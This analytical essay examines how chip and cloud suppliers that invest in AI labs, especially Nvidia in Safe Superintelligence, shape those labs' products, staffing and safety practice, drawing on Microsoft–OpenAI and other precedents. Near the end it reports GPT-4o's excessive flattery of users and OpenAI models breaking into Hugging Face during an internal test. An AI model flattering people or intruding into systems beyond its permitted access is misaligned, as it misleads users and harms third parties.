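Contract rights can have the same effect even when the supplier never uses them. A lab that must give its supplier advance notice of important decisions may avoid talks with a competitor because it would eventually have to disclose them. Regular meetings and engineer exchanges also help the lab's staff learn what the supplier would dislike. The right to be consulted may therefore have its greatest effect on plans that the lab drops before consulting the supplier.

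The clearest evidence that labs adapt their plans to a supplier's expected reaction would be an internal document in which managers rejected a plan for that reason. The FTC could have obtained one through its orders, which covered influence over products, prices and staff. The readable parts of the published report contain no such document. The labs may not have adapted their plans, or FTC staff may have left the example out to protect a company's secrets. Managers may also never have recorded the reason, either because they dropped the plan after a short conversation or because a note about fear of a major investor could embarrass them later.

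Former employees might remember such conversations, but confidentiality agreements could stop them from speaking, and an employee who left after a dispute might exaggerate. Researchers could instead compare labs that have supplier-investors with similar labs that do not, but they would find few to compare and would struggle to separate cause from effect. A lab that already prefers Nvidia's chips is probably more likely to accept Nvidia's money, so its later use of those chips would be weak evidence that the investment influenced it.

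Watching one lab after its supplier drops a product line or changes strategy for reasons unrelated to the lab would be more informative. If the lab had avoided certain projects because it thought the supplier would object, it might return to them once the supplier no longer had a reason to object. But outsiders would have to know which projects the lab was considering before and after the change, and a lab as secretive as SSI does not disclose them.

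## What happened when earlier labs depended on a supplier-investor

Companies rarely publish their executives' messages about a partner, but a lawsuit has made many of Microsoft's and OpenAI's public. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, later sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft for helping it do so. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Musk's lawyers chose the latest exhibits to support his claims, so messages that favour the two companies may be missing.

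The documents matter for SSI because OpenAI was once in a similar position. In 2019 it had almost no revenue, needed more compute than it could afford and wanted to avoid building a product. It then sold a stake to a cloud company.

### OpenAI's search for compute before 2019

In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. That August Sam Altman, one of its founders, told Musk he had negotiated a donation from Microsoft of $50 million of compute over three years. He complained that Amazon had been difficult about its terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return. OpenAI made Microsoft's Azure its main cloud in November.

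An internal Microsoft presentation listed what the company hoped to gain from OpenAI, none of which required OpenAI to sell anything. Microsoft would take a famous customer from Amazon, improve its reputation in AI, draw attention to Azure's new GPU service and attract developers and startups.

A year later OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's newest GPUs to train a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

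Altman also offered to share OpenAI's technology and intellectual property in exchange for more support, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was not sure what Microsoft would gain, but he worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and criticise Azure.

OpenAI was funded mainly by donations in these years, yet it used three companies' clouds in about two years. None of the three owned part of OpenAI, and until the Dota project it needed so little compute that Amazon and Microsoft gave most of it away. Microsoft could do little to keep OpenAI from leaving, but it also had little to lose by refusing a request.

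### Microsoft's first $1 billion

By 2019 OpenAI had set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. The company could take investors' money but limited their returns. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that a product would be the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license anything if doing so conflicted with its mission. Five years later, SSI's founders gave a similar reason for avoiding product cycles, though they did not mention licensing.

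By June 2019 Microsoft had a more urgent reason to want OpenAI as a customer. That month chief technology officer Kevin Scott and finance chief Amy Hood sent Microsoft's board a memo asking it to approve the investment in OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report on Scott's trial testimony. Scott warned that Google had used its own training systems to pull ahead in AI. Microsoft needed a customer whose demands would show its engineers what to build, and it lacked the experienced staff to create such a project quickly on its own.

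Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to develop AI in-house. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it compute than from its capped return on the investment.

The investment also gave Microsoft an effective veto over whether OpenAI could change its structure, merge with another company or dissolve. Those decisions needed investors' approval, with each investor's vote counted in proportion to the money it had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the total. If that figure reflects the full $1 billion, all the other investors together had put in about $176 million.

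Nvidia has provided more than half of SSI's known funding, but this probably doesn't give it a majority of votes. Later buyers of ordinary shares usually pay more per share, so each dollar buys fewer votes. Nvidia would need a special right of approval to have the power that Microsoft had.

Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who handled the deal's later stages, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. Microsoft may not have wanted to interfere, or OpenAI may never have asked for anything it expected Microsoft to refuse.

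OpenAI got what it needed from the deal. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor.

### From licensing to selling a product

In June 2020, eleven months after writing that a product would change its focus, OpenAI announced an API that let other companies use its models. It began charging for the API later that year. OpenAI had also planned to license some of its technology, and in September it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft.

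The disclosed documents do not show that Microsoft asked for the interface. OpenAI said at the time that the income would help pay for its research, and that keeping the model on its own systems would let it cut off users who misused it. The cost of training larger models alone may explain the change, since $1 billion would not have lasted long.

Microsoft's part in OpenAI's commercial plans is clearer from 2021 onward. In February of that year, while the companies were negotiating another investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In March they agreed that Microsoft would invest up to $2 billion, but they did not disclose the deal until January 2023.

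Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. In response, OpenAI hired more people to sell its technology and built up its business with large companies.

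This is the clearest documented case of a supplier-investor changing the priorities of a lab with little income. The evidence is Murati's account of what Altman said, and Altman may have exaggerated Microsoft's demand to motivate his staff. The $100 million target was also tiny compared with the investment. Microsoft probably cared less about the money than about evidence that customers would pay for OpenAI's models, because those customers would also create demand for Azure.

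OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman replied that he hoped to be ready by the end of the month because OpenAI had run out of capacity, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella said sooner was best. OpenAI launched a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February, after a delay for legal reasons. Altman had already planned the subscription, so Nadella's answer could have affected little more than its timing.

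Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Before the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more valuable company. Nadella testified, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, so it diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams to OpenAI. Microsoft had good reason to press for a return but few ways to punish OpenAI without harming itself.

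### Inflection AI

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022. Its chatbot, Pi, was free, and the company earned very little. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Inflection said it was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia and CoreWeave, so Nvidia probably got some of its investment back as sales.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products. The press reported that Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models, and that Inflection would use the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and began selling AI systems to businesses.

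Microsoft wanted experienced people to lead its consumer products, partly to rely less on OpenAI, and it got them from Inflection by offering jobs and cash, which it could have done without owning shares. Meta, for example, hired Daniel Gross from SSI in 2025 and was not known to own any of SSI. Being a shareholder may still have helped Microsoft, since it presumably knew how Inflection was doing and could expect other investors to welcome a payment. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board.

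Inflection's founders may have wanted to leave anyway. Pi had about six million monthly users that March, far fewer than ChatGPT, and brought in almost no money. Inflection would have needed billions more to train competitive models, while Microsoft could give the same researchers chips immediately. Microsoft was not the publicly named supplier of Inflection's large cluster, so there is little reason to think it forced the outcome by threatening to withhold compute. A lab with paying customers might have had an easier alternative, such as raising another round.

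Nvidia, by contrast, had no obvious use for a consumer chatbot team, and Inflection's researchers would keep using its GPUs at Microsoft. It may hardly matter to a chip company if a lab's staff move to another large customer.

### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab with no significant revenue, in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Google wanted the lab's researchers. DeepMind's founders sold to get money and computing power for work that might take decades, and they also obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology.

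DeepMind is an imperfect precedent because Google owned all of it. Its later revenue came almost entirely from other parts of Alphabet, which used its research to improve products and data centres. According to its accounts, DeepMind had about £266 million of revenue in 2019 and lost about £477 million. An Alphabet company also cancelled £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing to the change.

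Google could refuse to give up control of DeepMind simply because it owned the lab. DeepMind also needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year that it could not earn elsewhere, so its founders could hardly threaten to leave with the lab. Google did not have to be hostile to refuse, since few companies would give up control of a subsidiary they had funded for seven years, particularly one whose research was becoming useful to their main business.

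In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the combined unit developed Gemini. The success of ChatGPT five months earlier explains the merger's timing better than the failed talks do.

Before that, Google had paid for nine years of work that led to AlphaGo and to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, while DeepMind sold almost nothing to the public. A supplier with enough money can therefore be patient for a long time. Google became less patient for a reason that had little to do with DeepMind's work: a competitor's product threatened Google's own business.

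### Microsoft and the dismissal of Altman

By 2023 OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year and Microsoft had committed $13 billion to it. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on that investment. Altman said that year, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who founded SSI the following year, was one of the four directors behind the decision. The board did not consult Microsoft. Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

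Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary over the weekend and offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had been promised. Nadella testified that he would have preferred another solution but feared the staff would join a competitor. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days.

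The job offer made the employees' threat much more believable. Microsoft could also give them the kind of machines they already used, and it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board also gave way for other reasons. The directors had not explained the dismissal well, many employees were loyal to Altman, and some were about to sell shares in a deal that his departure put at risk. The employees might have followed him to a new company even without Microsoft.

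During the negotiations, Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should join the new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that their ties to Microsoft's competitors were the reason. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, later became a director.

Smith considered the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella pointed out in court that OpenAI's people had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. But OpenAI had a strong reason to ask the company that supplied nearly all its compute.

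### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's exclusivity

OpenAI reduced Microsoft's exclusive rights in stages after this.

| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Permission to use other clouds for new capacity | The right to make the first offer to supply it |
| October 2025 | Freedom to buy new capacity without offering it to Microsoft first | A stake of about 27 per cent, a $250 billion commitment to Azure and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
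| April 2026 | Permission to sell all its products on any cloud | A non-exclusive licence until 2032, first release of products on Azure in most cases, and a capped share of revenue until 2030 |

The October 2025 deal shows that an early contract right can matter for years. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has both shareholders and a stated social purpose. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered this change. OpenAI also needed to complete it by the end of the year to receive money from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

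Microsoft's bankers estimated OpenAI's value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's own bankers estimated it at $353 billion. The two companies settled on a 32.5 per cent stake for Microsoft, which fell to 27 per cent after SoftBank's investment. At the deal's implied valuation of $500 billion, the 27 per cent stake was worth $135 billion.

OpenAI agreed to the veto when it had almost no revenue, and it still had to negotiate with Microsoft in 2025, when it earned more than $20 billion. If SSI gave Nvidia a similar right in 2026, that right could outlast SSI's need for Nvidia's money.

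Six days after the October deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. It reached a much larger agreement with Amazon in February 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI at first insisted that little had changed, saying in a joint statement that their contracts had always allowed for such partnerships. Azure was still the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's "stateless" interfaces, which answer each request without keeping a record of earlier ones.

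The arrangement soon caused trouble. Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* cites reports that Microsoft considered legal action in March over the $50 billion Amazon deal. It also quotes a leaked memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, saying the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Some business customers presumably wanted to use OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud, where they already kept their data. OpenAI therefore had a reason to resist its supplier that SSI lacks, because SSI has no customers.

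OpenAI (2026) announced the latest terms on 27 April. According to the text Microsoft published, Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will stop once they total $38 billion, according to a report cited by GeekWire.

OpenAI won this freedom partly because of its revenue and partly because so many other companies wanted to supply and fund it. According to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft took part in the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in March. Microsoft may also have been happy to let others pay for some of the construction. Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, would exceed $100 billion by June.

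Microsoft still earns a great deal from OpenAI without exclusivity. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11 per cent of its revenue. That is more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft's approval rights amounted to control of OpenAI, but the trial did not settle this. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its charitable obligations. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

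### Anthropic's several suppliers

Anthropic has paying customers and has avoided relying on one supplier-investor. Amazon and Google both own stakes in it, reportedly without voting rights. In March 2025 the New York Times reported, citing court filings, that Google owned 14 per cent, could not own more than 15 per cent and had no board seat or observer rights.

In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic, Microsoft up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure. It now has agreements with the three largest cloud companies and uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

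Each supplier wanted Anthropic to use its chips or cloud, and each succeeded. But no supplier has all of Anthropic's business, so a dispute with one would leave Anthropic with some compute while it looked for more.

Anthropic may have used several suppliers mainly for reasons other than protecting its independence. Chips were scarce, and it probably needed more than any one supplier could deliver. Its customers also wanted to buy Claude through whichever cloud they already used. Anthropic still depends heavily on Google's TPUs and lease guarantees.

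SSI would find this approach hard to copy, because it has few engineers to maintain software for three types of chip and much less business to offer each supplier.

### Where the suppliers got their way

Suppliers succeeded most often in getting labs to use their chips or clouds. They had more varied success with commercial use and staff.

| Lab | Chips and cloud | Commercial use | Staff and control |
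|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2022 | Azure only | Licence for Microsoft; reported revenue target | Microsoft could block major decisions |
| Inflection | Large cluster of Nvidia GPUs | Licence for Microsoft | Microsoft hired most of the staff |
| DeepMind | Google's computers | Research used across Alphabet | Google refused legal independence |
| OpenAI, 2023–2026 | Azure first, then several clouds | Licence for Microsoft, no longer exclusive | Microsoft influenced the choice of directors |
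| Anthropic | Each supplier's chips or cloud, none exclusively | Sales through suppliers' clouds | No visible effect |

The labs often wanted the same things as their suppliers. In 2019, OpenAI needed a supercomputer as much as Microsoft needed a demanding customer, and Inflection would have bought Nvidia's GPUs even if Nvidia had not been a shareholder. The cases where the two sides wanted different things are more informative. OpenAI had hoped to avoid making a product but later set a revenue target that Microsoft reportedly wanted, and DeepMind asked for independence but did not get it.

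The two labs with substantial revenue ended up with more freedom to choose their suppliers. But both were also among the most admired labs in the world, and rival suppliers were eager to fund them, so two cases are not enough to tell how much of that freedom came from revenue. SSI has interest from rival suppliers but no revenue, so it doesn't exactly match either group.

A supplier's demands also seem to depend on what it sells. Microsoft could resell OpenAI's models to its own business customers, and it asked for a licence, early releases and income. Nvidia has no comparable business, and the documents disclosed so far do not show it pressing Inflection or any other lab for a product.

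### Effects on safety practice

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the board had examined several models, and that the companies had created it well before any law required such reviews. This is the best-documented case of a supplier taking part in a lab's safety work. But Microsoft didn't say in its statement which company proposed the board, or whether OpenAI would have reviewed its models less carefully without it.

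Microsoft reportedly bypassed that board a year later. It tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the board had not approved it.

Former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell also described the incident at Musk's trial, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model did not pose a huge risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low.

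Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a similar Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot publicly even though OpenAI had warned it about the risks of using an unreleased version of GPT-4.

In both cases Microsoft was careless with a model it had a right to use. Neither report shows that Microsoft made OpenAI lower the standards for its own releases. A lab's safety rules may still give the public little protection if a supplier can release the same model without following them. SSI would face this problem only if it licensed a model to Nvidia or Alphabet, and neither company has announced such a licence.

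Microsoft's 2019 veto may also have weakened one of OpenAI's safety promises. OpenAI had pledged to stop competing with another responsible lab, and help it, if that lab came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of the New Yorker investigation, says that Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, found that Microsoft could block the mergers that such help might require. OpenAI never tried to act on the pledge, so Microsoft never had to decide whether to block a merger.

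OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated away another safeguard. Under the original terms, OpenAI's nonprofit board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. The October 2025 deal gave that decision to an independent panel and guaranteed Microsoft's rights until 2032 whatever the panel decided. The companies removed the clause in April 2026. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want it gone, and OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through other clouds.

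These changes limited what OpenAI's nonprofit could do with its most advanced technology, but they did not alter how OpenAI tests its models. Google's refusal to make DeepMind independent similarly left DeepMind's safety research in place and kept the final decisions with Alphabet. No clear example has emerged of a supplier changing safety practice at Inflection or Anthropic. The published court documents do not show that Microsoft's revenue target led OpenAI to spend less time on testing.

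## Whether supplier influence replaces customer pressure

Customers affect an AI lab in two ways. They push it to release products quickly, because a slow lab loses sales to its competitors. They also find faults in those products and penalize the lab by complaining in public or taking their money elsewhere. A lab without revenue or products on the market is subject to neither effect.

Without customers pushing for releases, researchers have more time to be careful, but they also have no customers to find faults, so they may not learn where more care was needed. A supplier-investor that restored only the pressure to release would leave a lab in a hurry with nobody checking its work. It could do much of the good that customers do, without rushing anyone, if it restored only the scrutiny.

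### The push to release

In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, SSI's chief executive said that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them. They need large staffs of engineers and salespeople, much of their research goes into product features, and much of their compute goes to answering customers' requests.

Sutskever also suspected that wanting a successful release distorts research. A lab wants its new model to do well on published tests, so researchers take ideas for training from those tests, perhaps without meaning to. He thought this could help explain why models score highly on hard tests but keep reintroducing the same programming bug.

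SSI has no customers waiting for its next release. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) quotes the company's phrase for its approach, "scale in peace". Sutskever argued that this approach also makes SSI's money go further. When Dwarkesh Patel mentioned estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, about twice what SSI had raised in total, Sutskever replied that larger labs spread their compute over many more projects.

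### How customers find and punish faults

Dwarkesh Patel raised the other side of the argument in the same interview, saying he could not think of another kind of engineering in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about safety. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find. He attributed both improvements mostly to people using these systems, noticing failures and correcting them.

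The comparison with aviation works less well for a system powerful enough to do lasting damage the first time it fails. Engineers can learn from a crash because aviation carries on afterwards. But this is also a reason to release weaker systems first, while their failures are still small. A lab that goes straight to superintelligence gives up the chance to learn from those smaller failures.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) explained how customers correct a firm. He assumed that a firm's performance sometimes gets worse for no lasting reason, and that it can recover if someone draws its managers' attention to the problem. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a dissatisfied customer can buy from a rival (exit), complain to the producer (voice), or wait patiently for the product to improve (loyalty).

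Exit hurts a firm but gives it little information. Suppose a lab has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and 5 per cent of them leave. The lab loses $1 million a month and knows that something is wrong, but the cause could be the price, a competitor's new model or a fault in the lab's own model. Two hundred complaints about the same wrong answer would cost the lab almost nothing, and it would know where to look. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a later discussion of Hirschman's theory, describes voice as "rich in information" for this reason.

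Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person complaining can leave. People who use a free model can complain and stop using it, but they have no payments to withhold. If SSI released a free model, it would therefore face some of the pressure that customers provide, without gaining any revenue.

In one well-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered people excessively. Within days, users were posting examples online of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging risky decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

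In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI explained why it had missed the problem. The results of its usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop future launches.

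Complaints mattered more than cancellations here, since few subscribers would have had time to cancel in three days. But users had also contributed to the fault, because the update had trained the model partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained about losing the older model, and OpenAI gave it back to paying subscribers within days. Customers press a lab for the models they like, which are sometimes safer and sometimes less safe.

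Customers also can't find faults in a model they have never used. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that one of them was an unreleased system more capable than those OpenAI offered at the time. Hugging Face learned of the problem before any customer could have tried that model. A lab without revenue or customers could have the same kind of accident.

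### Customers and supplier-investors compared

A supplier-investor can also use exit and voice. It can exit by refusing to invest again or by stopping its supply of chips, and it can use voice by telling the lab's managers what it thinks.

| | Customers | Supplier-investors |
|---|---|---|
| What they want | A useful, reliable and affordable product | Sales of chips or cloud services, a rising share value, a showcase for their hardware and knowledge of future demand |
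| What they can see | The released model's answers, but not how the lab made it | Possibly unreleased research, spending plans and use of compute, depending on the contract |
| What they can withhold | Fees, usage and recommendations | The next investment, scarce chips and technical help |
| How many there are | Hundreds of millions for the most popular chatbot | Usually between one and four |
| Is the pressure public? | Often, on social media and in the press | Rarely, because meetings and contracts are confidential |

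The difference in numbers matters most for rare faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A supplier's engineers who tried 10,000 random conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If the public had ten million conversations with the model each day, the fault would appear about ten times. Expert testers would do better than the engineers because they look where they expect trouble, but the flattering version of GPT-4o still got past expert testers.

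Before a model is released, a supplier can be better placed than customers to spot problems. Supplier engineers with access to the lab's research might notice that a training method rewards the wrong behaviour, which customers could learn only from the results. The engineers might also see signs of an accident in the unreleased model.

Losing one subscriber barely affects a lab, but losing a supplier could stop its work. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* notes that voice denies a firm the easy option of getting rid of its most demanding customers. A lab that depends on one supplier could hardly drop that supplier anyway, so it has to listen to whatever the supplier asks for.

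Whether a supplier would choose to complain is harder to predict. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, by Beard, Macher and Mayo, studied complaints about local telephone service and showed that, in theory, an industry's structure could raise or lower the number of complaints. One plausible reason is that a customer with many alternatives can leave instead of complaining, but is also more likely to get a response by threatening to leave. A supplier-investor may struggle to sell its shares in a private lab, which gives it some reason to complain rather than leave.

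### Whether suppliers restore the commercial push

In a lab without revenue, suppliers could restore the commercial push, restore the discipline, or do neither. Almost no one has argued fully for any of these positions, but several journalists' accounts of Nvidia's motives contain parts of each argument.

Most of them described a commercial strategy. 卜 wrote in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* that Nvidia invests in star founders so that well-known labs choose its chips first, and compared SSI with Thinking Machines Lab, which received a similar investment in March 2026. 余 thought SSI was the best possible test case for Nvidia's next chips. The Decoder emphasised the competition with Google.

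None of these accounts claims that Nvidia is pressing SSI to release a product. That conclusion would depend on which of Nvidia's interests matters most. Larger training runs bring in sales immediately, even if the lab never releases anything. A lab can also serve as a showcase without a product, as SSI did when Google advertised it as a TPU user. An interest in early results could give Nvidia a reason to press for a release, because a public success would raise the value of Nvidia's shares and help the lab pay for more chips.

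Suppose a lab will buy $4 billion of Nvidia's chips before it releases a model. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia earns $3 billion on them even if the lab never releases one. If a successful product would then let the lab buy another $20 billion of chips, Nvidia would earn $15 billion more. While other investors are still willing to fund the lab's research, Nvidia has little reason to hurry the lab. Once those investors become reluctant, a product may be the only way to pay for the larger order, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to ask for one.

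Pressure from a supplier may therefore come later than pressure from customers would. But it may come sooner if the lab grows quickly, since a tenfold increase in compute uses up cash much faster.

Two pieces of weak evidence suggest a push towards release. Thinking Machines released its first model trained on Nvidia's hardware in July 2026, according to 卜, about four months after Nvidia invested. But it already sold a product and may have planned the model long before the investment. Globes also published an unsourced estimate that investors were pressing Sutskever for a product. This may have meant only the venture firms, which have more reason to be impatient than the compute suppliers because they earn nothing from SSI's spending.

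The clearest precedent is OpenAI's reported revenue target, which came from Microsoft, a supplier that could resell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Alphabet resembles Microsoft more than Nvidia does, because Google Cloud already sells access to AI models. Alphabet could earn money from a model that SSI released, although the model might compete with Gemini.

Suppliers have a clearer interest in the size of a lab's experiments than in its release dates. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that companies love scaling, which means using more data and compute in an established method, because it is a low-risk way to invest. Research on new ideas is harder to fund because nobody knows what it will produce. Chip suppliers have another reason to prefer scaling, since a lab that made a breakthrough with a few hundred chips would buy few chips until it expanded.

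Supplier influence differs from customer pressure because someone who pays for a chatbot doesn't care how many chips the lab used to train it and would welcome a cheaper method that gave the same answers. A lab funded by a compute supplier might favour the research plan that needs more chips, even without any pressure to sell the result. If larger training runs produce more capable systems, the lab could also take on greater internal risks long before it releases a model.

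### Whether suppliers restore the discipline

An informed investor could in principle examine a lab more thoroughly than any customer. It can ask to see unreleased work, hire experts to evaluate that work, and withhold funding if the results are unsatisfactory. A lab without revenue could not ignore the loss of that funding.

余 comes closest to suggesting that Nvidia has this role, guessing that safety may have been one reason for its investment in SSI. On the day of the SSI announcement, Nvidia also said it would join Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others in an alliance to build and share open-source safety tools in response to the attack on Hugging Face. 余 does not list SSI among the founding members, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not joined. The alliance shows that Nvidia has some interest in AI safety, but not that it set any safety conditions for SSI.

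Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Nvidia described SSI's goal as a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, where "aligned" roughly means that it reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. They did not claim that Nvidia had tested whether the research would achieve this, and nobody has reported that Nvidia's look at the research was a safety review. It may have been an ordinary check before a large purchase of shares, mainly to learn whether the research works and how many chips it will need.

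An investor's scrutiny can discourage ineffective research without discouraging dangerous research. An investor would refuse to fund a method that didn't work, however harmless. It might readily fund one that worked extremely well and that nobody knew how to control, because the lab that developed it could become very valuable and would need a lot of hardware.

Nvidia's incentives depend on how widely an accident would be felt. Suppose it expects to invest $5 billion in a lab and earn $3 billion from selling it chips, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the lab will cause a serious accident. If the accident destroyed only the lab, Nvidia would still invest, because its expected loss would be 5 per cent of its stake, or $250 million, while most of the harm would fall on other people.

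But if governments responded by stopping all sales of AI chips for three months, Nvidia would lose about $87 billion of gross profit at its recent rate of sales. Five per cent of that is about $4.3 billion, more than it expected to earn from the lab. A company that supplies almost every lab therefore has some reason to prevent an accident at any one of them, and an ordinary customer does not. This is the best argument that suppliers could discipline labs. It assumes that Nvidia takes the danger seriously, that it expects a severe response from governments, and that refusing a lab would stop the work. The lab might get its chips from Google instead.

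Investors also can't apply pressure as steadily as customers can. Users of GPT-4o could complain at any time, but an investor has the most influence when the lab needs money. Between funding rounds, its influence depends on what the contract allows. If Nvidia has already handed over its full investment in SSI and has no continuing right to see the research, it might not learn of a fault at all. If it did, it would have to threaten SSI's chip supply or its own next investment to make SSI correct the fault.

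SSI's ideas about how AI should learn might also limit what an inspection before release could find. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that he imagines something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which knows little at first and learns its jobs by trial and error after release. Globes reported, on thin evidence, that SSI's model can keep changing as it reads. Nvidia could examine such a model before launch and still know little about how it would behave after a year of work in hospitals or banks. Its users would be better placed to notice if it had learned something harmful.

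Customers who found a serious fault in a model would also be more likely than investors to tell others. On 25 August 2026, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's investors, wrote that he had received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model, but 机器之心 treated his post as one of several clues that SSI was about to launch. If he meant SSI's model, some of the first people outside SSI to try it had a financial interest in its success. An investor who found a serious fault might tell the lab at once, but would have good reason not to tell anyone else.

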